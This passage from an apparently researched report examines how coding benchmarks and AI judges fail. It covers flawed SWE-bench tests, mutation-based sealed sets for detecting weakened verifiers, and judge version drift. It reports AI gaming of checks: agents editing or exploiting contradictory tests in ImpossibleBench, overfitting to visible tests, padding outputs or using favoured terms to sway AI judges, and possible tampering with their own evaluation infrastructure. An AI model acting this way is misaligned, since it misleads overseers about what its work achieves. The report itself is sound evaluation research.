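The password example is less clear-cut. The problem report, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is a request for a different way of passing the password and doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. If users may store a password as a number, the 25 patches are wrong. If they may not, the new test enforces a precaution that the developer happened to take. Someone who knows what behaviour Django guarantees has to decide which is the case.

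All three methods that add tests treat the reference fix as correct, so their tests can require its incidental details. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53 of them, despite the earlier steps meant to prevent this. In one task, the bug was that pytest, a testing tool, crashed when it displayed certain data. The reference fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer, though the bug report hadn't asked for a limit.

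The researchers corrected or removed these tests before calculating their main results. They describe 53 out of 500 (10.6%) as a false-negative rate, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with bad tests. A false-negative rate would be the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which nobody has measured for SWE-ABS. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and sorted them by type of error, but they had no category for patches that were correct.

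They also report results without the 53 tasks, which give a more cautious estimate. The number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of those originally accepted. So 23% of the rejections came from the 11% of tasks whose tests had needed repair. Those rejections deserve the closest scrutiny, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

PROBE checks its tests by rewriting the reference fix without changing what the code does, for example by renaming variables or reordering independent lines, and discarding any test that a rewritten version fails. This removes tests that depend on how the code looks. This check wouldn't catch the 42-character rule, because every rewritten version would keep the limit. To catch such tests, PROBE relies on a language model's judgement.

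Two of PROBE's designers then examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged them all to be wrong, although they mention elsewhere that one rejection was ambiguous. If that one was a mistake, the true share of wrongful rejections could be as high as about 8%, or more if several of the 66 patches came from the same task. This is the best evidence any of these methods has produced on wrongful rejections, but the designers were judging their own tests.

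Reviewers who didn't have to reach a verdict were much less certain. Wang and colleagues generated tests to find any difference in behaviour between an accepted patch and the reference, and found one in 29.6% of the patches. They inspected 77 of the patches that differed, judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. Their method also picks up differences that don't matter, so we should expect more doubt than with PROBE. Even so, the undecided cases suggest that many tasks don't specify enough to settle whether an unusual patch is right.

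Writing tests that are neither too weak nor too strict is also difficult for current models. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this on 619 tasks with collections of correct and incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues report that the most successful system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix on 59% of tasks. Its tests did this and also judged every sampled patch correctly on only 9% of all tasks. The tasks were chosen because they were hard to write tests for. The labels came from the original tests, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

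### When the original tests reject correct work

While these researchers looked for wrong patches that pass, OpenAI examined failures. In February 2026, it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended that other developers do the same. Its reasons were that the tests rejected correct work and that models had seen the answers in training.

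OpenAI had selected 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool read type annotations, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which isn't mentioned in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For one of these tasks, the description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

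These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. About 82 tasks were flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks had this kind of problem even after the original screening.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges read the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and flagged a task if both judges thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks with known answers, this procedure flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. In SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One of these tasks was to stop a date field from crashing when someone entered an enormous year. The tests required it to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentions.

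A model then loosened the strict requirements, and Aggarwal and Hu retested 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks; 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches then passed, and most of the ones they inspected missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of the 2,186 patches that the strict tests had wrongly rejected. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

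Strict tests also reward agents for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the name from Django's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

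Stronger tests can't correct for this, because their designers keep only tests that the reference fix passes. An agent that had memorised the Django password fix would include the conversion to text and pass both the old and new tests, while one that worked out its own fix might fail the new test.

### What the mutants revealed and the leaderboard couldn't

The benchmark's tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones, and each audit was suited to finding only one of these errors. OpenAI examined tasks that a model often failed, so it had little chance of finding wrong patches that passed. SWE-ABS examined accepted patches, so it could not find correct ones that the original tests had rejected. Its tests lowered scores by an average of 14.56 points, or about 73 tasks per agent, while loosening the strict tests would have raised the median submission's score by up to 45 tasks.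 The two numbers come from different sets of submissions and may both be too high, so the difference between them isn't a reliable correction. But they show that a score could be nearly right overall even if it counts the wrong tasks as solved.

A leaderboard can't separate these errors because it shows only how many patches passed. In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, but those figures don't show which passing patches were right. A surviving mutant identifies a particular task, a particular behaviour and usually a repair. Mutants can be tested before any agent attempts the task, so the benchmark's designers could have run this audit before publishing the first score. SWE-ABS costs about $2.50 per task, not counting the work of inspecting the new tests by hand.

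Moving to harder tasks didn't solve the problem. OpenAI initially recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger code changes and several programming languages. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and at least one previously accepted patch failed on 97 of them (64.7%). Scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. Before the tests were strengthened, the best agent scored only 45.89%, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign of rigorous testing. The 64.7% share is higher than the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified partly because the sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, but it gives no sign that SWE-Bench Pro had better tests.

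By July 2026, frontier models had raised their pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That month OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes, but reviewers also reported tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was their most common complaint on 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

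## Detecting that an evaluation has been weakened

The tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted wrong patches from the day OpenAI released the benchmark. Other evaluations start out strong and weaken when someone changes the tests, the rubric or the judge.

### Why a pass rate can't settle the matter

Let q be the share of submissions that are correct. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct submission and a share m of the wrong ones. The pass rate is then

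q + (1 − q)m.

If 60% of submissions are correct (q) and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong ones (m), the pass rate is 64%. If the pass rate then rises to 70%, it cannot show whether q has risen to about 67% or the systems are no better and m has risen to 25%.

A change in the mix of work can also distort an overall rate. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 code changes involving AI agents with 95,759 that showed no trace of one. About 60% of each group included changes to tests. But among changes of the same size within the same project, the odds of including test changes were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. The overall rates hid this difference because the agents worked mostly in projects where people changed tests less often. If a benchmark's tasks vary from month to month, its overall score can hide a real difference in the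 same way.

Grading the same work twice avoids both problems. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the average score fell by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that made this change between two years would have seen its students' scores drop sharply, even if they wrote just as well as before.

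### Building and using a sealed set

The mutants and clean parents in a sealed set never change, so a change in the verdicts must come from the verifier or from chance. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the same principle to monitor AI products. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Those scores are sensitive to changes in the judge but not in the product.

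An auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Build the set. Choose clean parents that resemble the work the evaluation normally grades, and plant vetted faults of every type that matters. Store each item with all the evidence the verifier would normally see.
2. Seal it. Give it to someone who doesn't build the verifier or depend on its results. Keep it away from the systems under evaluation and from any model that helps to maintain the tests.
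3. Run the current verifier on every item at least twice. Record which test, rubric criterion or judge rejected each mutant, as well as the overall verdict. Differences between the runs show how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed.
4. Run it again after every change to the tests, the rubric, the judge model, the prompt, the visible evidence or the software that runs the evaluation.
5. Compare the verdicts pair by pair. List the kills that the verifier has lost and gained, and the clean parents on which its verdict has changed.
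6. Examine each lost kill to find out what caused it.

The auditor should also rerun the set on a schedule, because providers can update or retire a hosted model without notice. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends continually revalidating AI judges for this reason.

The software that runs the evaluation belongs on the list because it can fail too. Sion and April discovered after their experiment that their program had called every test without arguments. Tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct one, so 282 valid tests looked invalid. In an audit, flags on the clean parents would expose such a defect immediately.

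If the verifier's builders can see the mutants, they can revise its rubric until it catches those particular ones. The score then recovers, but the verifier may still miss similar faults. The auditor can instead report scores for each fault type and withhold the mutants. If the builders need to see a mutant to make a repair, the auditor should retire it, score an unused mutant of the same type with both the old and the new verifier, and then add that one to the set.

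Sometimes the requirements change for a good reason, and an old clean parent is no longer correct. The auditor then has to remove the pair containing it, preferably before seeing the new verdicts, because afterwards it would be easy to explain away an inconvenient result by declaring the item out of date.

### Comparing the verdicts before and after

Suppose a verifier killed 170 of 200 mutants before a change and 150 afterwards, so its mutation score fell from 85% to 75%. The auditor sorts the mutants by whether the verifier killed them before the change and whether it killed them afterwards.

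| | Killed after the change | Survived after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Killed before the change | 144 | 26 |
| Survived before the change | 6 | 24 |

The verifier lost 26 kills and gained 6. If the change made no difference and the verdicts merely fluctuated, each of these 32 mutants was equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6, in either direction:

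p = 2 × [C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 6)] / 2³² ≈ 0.0005,

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 32 mutants. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of mutants would give a p-value of about 0.012, which is much weaker evidence from the same data.

A small set of mutants may not show whether the verifier has weakened. With 30 mutants, losing four kills and gaining one also lowers the score by 10 percentage points, but p = 0.375. The auditor can't rule out chance, but also can't conclude that the verifier is unchanged. If the verifier gains no kills, it has to lose at least six for p to fall below 0.05.

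The McNemar test is most useful for AI judges and other verifiers whose verdicts vary. A reliable test suite gives the same verdict every time, so missing one mutant it used to kill proves that it no longer catches that fault.

The same comparison applies to the clean parents. Suppose each of the 200 mutants has its own clean parent, and the verifier flagged 30 parents before the change and 8 afterwards. Its paired discrimination, the share of mutants flagged minus the share of parents flagged, was 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and is now 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. The verifier separates good work from bad as well as it did before, but it is more lenient and will accept more wrong results. That may be a reasonable trade if false alarms are a serious problem, but the people who rely on the evaluation should know about it. If the verifier still flagged 30 parents, its discrimination would have fallen to 0.60,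 and it would miss more errors without raising fewer false alarms.

### How large a set, and how often to test it

The right size for the sealed set depends on the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli calculated that re-scoring 20 essays would detect four of the five judge changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change was 19 points out of 1,000, and detecting it reliably took about 100 essays. Those judges gave numerical scores. A verifier that only accepts or rejects provides less information per item, so it may need a larger sealed set.

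Li found a similar effect after replacing one Gemini model with a slightly more lenient one. With 200 rated answers, and one re-scored for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 answers, and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only four.

Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who applies a 5% significance test after each of 20 harmless updates has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Li simulated the common practice of repeating a test on recent scores after every new observation, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

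Li's alternative is a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that the judge has shifted relative to the human ratings. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets make no money on average, and the probability that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With a threshold set for a false alarm rate of at most 10%, Li's monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 60 runs where the judge hadn't changed.

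A team may also be monitoring for the wrong kind of change. Li's main monitor, which tracks the product itself, detects only falling scores, as many dashboards do. A judge that becomes more lenient raises the scores, so this monitor can't detect it. Only the fixed answers revealed that the Gemini judge was more lenient.

### How overlapping checks hide a loss

A verifier can lose a check and still kill every mutant it killed before if another check catches the same mutants. Suppose a suite for the function min contains three tests, and the sealed set contains the first three faulty versions in the table.

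| Faulty version | min(1, 2) = 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | min(5, 3) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Always return b | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Always return a | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Always return 1 (not in the sealed set) | accepted | accepted | rejected |

If somebody deletes the test min(5, 3) = 3, the suite still kills all three mutants and its score stays at 100%, but a function that always returns 1 now passes.

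The record of which tests killed which mutants reveals the deletion. The mutant "always return a" is still killed, but by one test instead of two. Getting this record takes longer because the auditor has to run every test on every mutant instead of stopping at the first failure.

The same thing can happen with a panel of three AI judges that decides by majority. If all three reject a mutant and one of them later becomes too lenient, the panel still rejects it, two to one. But if a second judge makes the same mistake, the mutant will survive. Recording each judge's vote shows the decline before the panel's verdict changes.

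### Weakening the verifier on purpose

If an audit never raises an alarm, the verifier may be stable, or the audit may be unable to detect a change. An auditor can test whether the audit detects changes by removing one check from a copy of the verifier and running the copy on the sealed set. For example, the auditor could delete an assertion, drop a rubric criterion or hide the records an agent consulted. Whoever analyses the results should also receive results from an unchanged copy, without knowing which is which, so that the trial measures false alarms too.

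Routinely removing a check from an AI evaluation to see whether the mutation score changes is a proposal, not established practice. If the score doesn't change, the record of individual checks helps explain why. Other checks may also kill the mutants that the removed check killed, and then the audit should at least show that fewer checks now kill them. Or the removed check may never have killed any mutant in the set, and then the auditor needs to add faults that only this check should catch.

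Some experiments have already tried parts of the idea; Schuler and Zeller, for example, randomly deleted assertions. Li deliberately changed judges, though without weakening anything, and in one test told the same judge to grade more strictly. This lowered the product's scores and could easily have been mistaken for a decline in quality. With the best settings, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

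Mohammadi came closest to a full trial, using a simulated support desk with 200 planted faults that left the agent's reply unchanged. Mohammadi varied what the same model saw and what the prompt told it to do.

| Evidence shown | Instruction | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Request and reply only | Judge the reply | 0 |

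Loosening the instruction lowered the judge's detection rate by 31 percentage points. The judge still flagged all 100 faulty payments, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. A sealed set containing only faulty payments would have shown no loss.

### Coding agents that edit their own tests

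A coding agent can weaken a test suite by changing the tests when it can't make its code pass them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tests that contradicted the written specification and told the agents to follow the specification without modifying the tests, so an agent that obeyed would fail the tests. Leading models of the time often passed anyway, some mainly by editing the tests. Making the tests read-only prevented the editing but not other tricks, such as code that recognises a particular test. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

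Those tasks were impossible by design, so they show what agents may do under pressure rather than how often they do it. In ordinary projects, Milanese and colleagues found that changes involving agents deleted tests less often than other changes did. They also found that 0.79% of the existing tests modified with an agent's help had lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% of those modified without one.

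We can't conclude from these two percentages that agents weaken tests more often, because the losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in a typical project the statistical model strongly indicated the opposite. The count also ignored checks in separate helper functions, which some tests may have used. Milanese and colleagues concluded that their data didn't settle the question. They studied only changes that projects had accepted, so any weakening that a reviewer caught and rejected is missing. Their count also wouldn't detect an agent that kept an assertion but changed the expected answer.

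*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a more direct check. Four coding agents completed 504 steps and edited test files in 445 of them, as their tasks required. No agent marked a test to be skipped in any step, and no agent's code passed its own tests while failing the original ones. Running the original tests on the finished code is an easy precaution, but it can't protect tests that the agent is supposed to update.

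Adding mocks can also make tests check less, even if nobody deletes anything. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service, that returns prepared answers during a test. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 28% of other commits in the same projects. Mocks are often sensible, but a test that uses one will still pass if the real component breaks. Planting faults in the real component shows whether any other test catches them.

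### Judges that change between versions

The evidence that AI judges change is much clearer. All five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between judge versions showed a shift in severity larger than chance would explain. Two of the newer versions were more lenient, by 45 and 125 points, and three were more severe, by 19, 71 and 133 points. The provider also withdrew one of the judges during the study, and Sunkavalli detected this through regular checks with 12 fixed essays.

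A more lenient judge isn't necessarily a worse one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. They measured the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations, and how many of the top 30% of proposals changed when the judge changed.

| Judge change | Average score | Separation of sound and flawed, before → after | Top 30% replaced | Replaced beyond normal variation |
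|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | No clear change | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

The new Qwen model was more lenient but better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. An unchanged judge also ranks the proposals differently when it scores them again, and the last column allows for this. By that measure, the Gemma update changed the selection most, even though Gemma's average score barely moved.

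The Mistral model's scores did not collapse in the same way when it reviewed code, so a sealed set has to contain the kind of work the judge will grade. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that newer or larger judges weren't reliably better. Of the successive upgrades they compared, only one, from a very small Qwen model to the next size up, produced a robust improvement.

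Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on about 200 calls before switching to it. If it gives most items the same score or can't separate sound work from flawed work, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently from the old judge, the team should re-score old work with the new judge or keep the old judge. Adjusting the scores by a formula is enough only if the whole scale has shifted, because no formula can recover distinctions that the new judge doesn't make.

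### Models that help to build their own evaluations

AI companies now use models to maintain the evaluations those models will face. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that OpenAI used early versions of the model to debug its own training and diagnose test results and evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that, under time pressure, the company used the model to debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence the measurement of its capabilities. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises the company for acknowledging this risk and then largely dismissing it.

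These disclosures describe an opportunity for tampering but no known case of it. An honest mistake in a repair could weaken an evaluation just as much. Running a sealed set before and after the model's repairs would test for both problems, provided the model can't read or alter the set, the program that runs it or the recorded results.

### Running mutants at code review

A sealed set detects a weakening after the change is in place, but code review may catch it earlier. Google's engineers already see surviving mutants during review. To detect a weakened test, the review tool also has to run both the old and new tests on the same mutants.

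Suppose a contributor replaces the assertion min(2, 1) = 1 with one that requires only that the result be a number. The test still passes and coverage stays the same. But if the suite's only other test is min(1, 2) = 1, the suite no longer kills the mutant that always returns the first argument. A mutation testing tool can show the reviewer that mutant next to the edited assertion.

The comparison is harder when the same contribution changes both the program and its tests. An old test may fail on the new program because the requirements have changed, or because the contributor broke something and edited the test to hide it. Mutation testing can't show which of these happened, so a reviewer should examine every old test that fails on the new program.

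The main drawback of mutation testing is its running time. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, calculates that 1,000 mutants take about 83 hours if the test suite needs five minutes for each. It suggests mutating only critical code, and running a few relevant tests first, then the full suite only on the mutants that survive those. Its tools can also skip subtle changes to a line if the tests still pass with the line removed.

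Trail of Bits also warns against letting an agent write tests for surviving mutants without supervision. Suppose a program acts when a priority is at least 2, and a mutant acts only when the priority is greater than 2. An agent can kill the mutant by asserting that the program acts at exactly 2. But if the original rule was a bug, the new test asserts the wrong behavior, so someone has to check the rule against the requirement before accepting the test.

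### What a sealed set can and can't reveal

A sealed set can't detect leaked answers, because a system that has memorised a correct answer submits correct work, and the verifier is right to accept it. To look for leaks, the auditor can compare the system's results on old tasks with its results on new tasks of similar difficulty. The auditor can also show a model the start of a text and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Sunkavalli used this second method to test whether the judges had memorised the essays, with newly generated essays for comparison, and found no sign that they had. A negative result doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may remember text that it doesn't reproduce when prompted.

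A sealed set also can't show that somebody has chosen easier tasks, because the tasks aren't part of it. Evaluators can check for this by running an old model, with unchanged weights and settings, on both the old and new tasks. If it scores 40% on last year's tasks and 55% on this year's, with the same verifier, then this year's tasks are easier for it.

Finally, a verifier can enforce the wrong standard and still get a perfect score if the mutants and clean parents follow that standard too. Sion and April distinguish two gaps that checking work against a specification can't close. The specification may differ from what people need, so Sion and April rely on people to approve the requirements in advance. Its assumptions about the world may also be false, and they rely on real use to expose those mistakes.

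| What changed or went wrong | Can a sealed set reveal it? | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted or loosened a check | Yes, if the set contains faults that the check catches | Lost kills, or fewer checks rejecting the same mutant |
| Tests use a mock instead of a real component | Yes, if the set contains faults in that component | Those mutants now survive |
| The judge became more lenient | Yes | Lost kills, often with fewer flags on clean parents |
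| The judge gives nearly everything the same score | Yes | Lower paired discrimination |
| The judge no longer sees some of the evidence | Yes | Zero discrimination on faults visible only in that evidence |
| The testing software rejects everything | Yes | Flags on the clean parents |
| The system makes a new kind of error | No | Experts who check a sample of accepted work, then new mutants |
| The system has seen the answers | No | New tasks of similar difficulty, and attempts to make the system reproduce the answers |
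| Someone chose easier tasks | No | An unchanged older system, run on both sets of tasks |
| The standard measures the wrong thing | No | Review of the requirements by the people they serve, and results in real use |
| The system behaves differently when tested | No | Comparison with its behaviour in real use |

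## When the system being checked adapts to the verifier

Mutation testing assumes that programmers' mistakes don't depend on the tests. A programmer who types "greater than" for "less than" doesn't check whether a test would catch it, so the share of planted faults that the tests catch is some evidence of the share of real faults they catch. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, such mistakes are also usually small departures from a correct program.

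Neither assumption is safe once developers train a system to pass the verifier, or let it keep submitting answers until the verifier accepts one. Both processes remove the errors the verifier catches and leave those it misses, which is the most serious objection to relying on a mutation score. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and its verifier catches 95 of them. If training eliminates those 95, the verifier will catch none of the errors that remain, yet it will still kill 95% of mutants modelled on the original 100.

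### How retries defeat a 95% verifier

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If 20% of a system's answers are wrong and it tries each question once, the verifier accepts 80 correct answers and one wrong one for every 100 questions, so about 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Now suppose the system gets 20 tries at a question but can produce only wrong answers to it. If the attempts are independent, the verifier rejects all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it accepts at least one with probability 64%. If the system answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly on the first try and can't answer the other 20, the verifier will accept about 13 wrong answers along with the 80 correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 14%, although the verifier still rejects 95% of wrong answers.

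The result assumes that the attempts are independent. If the verifier accepted every wrong answer to one question in 20 and rejected every wrong answer to the others, retrying would make no difference. If the system learned from each rejection, it might need far fewer than 20 tries.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give the general formula. If a share α of attempts is correct and the verifier accepts a share ε of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

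(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this is 1.2%, but it is 49% on a hard question where only 5% of attempts are correct. The researchers also had human experts check solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, the experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong. The share was 35% where it took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. Two AI judges marked only 24% and 13% of the solutions in that last group wrong.

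*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied the same problem with short programming exercises. Models could resample until a program passed the original tests, and EvalPlus's much larger test suites then checked whether it was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, so some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

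Using a flawed verifier to select outputs can still improve results on balance. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot controller generated many candidate actions and a verifier picked one. Across 60 cases, raising the number of candidates from one to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But in one group of safety tasks, which the researchers chose because it showed the problem, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

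### The precedent in automatic program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. A typical repair tool took a faulty program and its tests, then tried many small changes until the program passed every test. Three such tools appeared very successful until *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined their patches. The benchmark had 105 defects, and RSRepair, one of the three tools, was evaluated on 24 of them.

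| Tool | Defects reportedly fixed | Defects with a patch that gave the right output on every test input | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (only removes functionality) | – | 27 | 3 |

The numbers in the second column are much lower than those in the first because some tests checked only that the program exited normally and ignored its output. Most of the remaining patches passed by removing functionality. For example, 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the other tools.

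Qi and colleagues concluded that tests suitable for human developers may not be suitable for automatic repair. Developers rarely fix a feature by removing it, so their tests don't need to guard against that. An auditor could probably have found many of these gaps beforehand by deleting blocks of code, as Niedermayr and colleagues did to find pseudo-tested methods. Very simple mutants can therefore reveal some of the gaps that optimisation exploits.

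When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected and stronger tests on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. This is better for users, who now see a failure instead of a false success, but the better tests didn't make GenProg more capable. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reached a similar conclusion on 224 Java bugs, where additional generated tests changed the patches but didn't turn incorrect ones into correct ones. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), a manual check found that only 11 of 84 patches that passed the tests were correct.

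*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, also 2015) measured the problem with two independent test suites. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' programming course. The tools repaired the programs using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then checked the results with a separate suite. The median patch that passed all the repair tests passed only 75% of the tests in the separate suite. Repair test suites with higher coverage led to better patches.

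The students' corrections also overfitted the tests, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students couldn't see the instructor's tests, but they could submit as often as they liked and learned each time how many tests had passed. People, too, may therefore stop behaving as the competent programmer hypothesis assumes when they can keep resubmitting work and seeing its score.

### Language models that fit their verifiers

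Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but they also overfit. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write patches for 449 tasks and, separately, tests based on the problem reports. Of the 229 patches that passed these generated tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. The share was 33.0% for GPT-4o.

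They then let Claude revise the patches that had failed. Another 22 now passed the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's tests. When they hid the generated tests and told Claude only whether it had passed, 14 patches passed, but 8 of those still failed the benchmark's tests. These samples are small, and the tasks that needed revision were probably harder to begin with. The audits of SWE-bench Verified also showed that the benchmark's tests are sometimes wrong.

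*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 30 larger projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. For a database, the visible tests tried each kind of query separately and the hidden ones mixed them. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on the search strategy.

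Stronger models had smaller gaps, but longer searches didn't reliably reduce them. The gap also tended to grow with project size, reaching at most 21 points for projects under 10,000 lines but 100 points for some over 25,000. An agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would show the same gap, so Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling all of it reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. Someone who sees only the visible tests would mistake either kind of failure for success.

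AI judges have also been exploited during training and automatic tuning. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the AI judge in an early verifier to accept wrong results. The developers fixed this by adding a style check. They also describe testing the verifier with altered versions of correct runs, but ordinary alterations would hardly resemble the agent's code-filled outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a less conspicuous case. A program that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score found that the judge favoured certain terms, so it instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. Because this broke no rule, a search for tampering would have found nothing.

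The direction of a verifier's mistakes may matter more in training than in an ordinary evaluation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that models in training exploited verifiers that were too lenient, while overly strict ones only diluted the training. The errors a verifier made when selecting between outputs predicted exploitation, but its accuracy did not. The experiments used one narrow kind of task and models of at most four billion parameters. If the pattern holds more widely, an auditor should report missed faults and false alarms separately before training begins, because paired discrimination gives them equal weight.

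### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a system exploited a test or made a mistake. ImpossibleBench removes most of this doubt because its tests contradict the specification the agent is told to follow. If the task were to write `min`, one version would require `min(1, 2)` to equal 2, and another would require it to equal both 1 and 2. No correct program passes either version, so a pass indicates that the agent exploited the tests.

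Zhong and colleagues made such versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the shorter problems.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report a flawed test. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting it stop and ask for a person lowered its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Each percentage therefore applies to a model in a particular setup. The percentages also don't measure how often a model exploits tests that a correct solution can pass.

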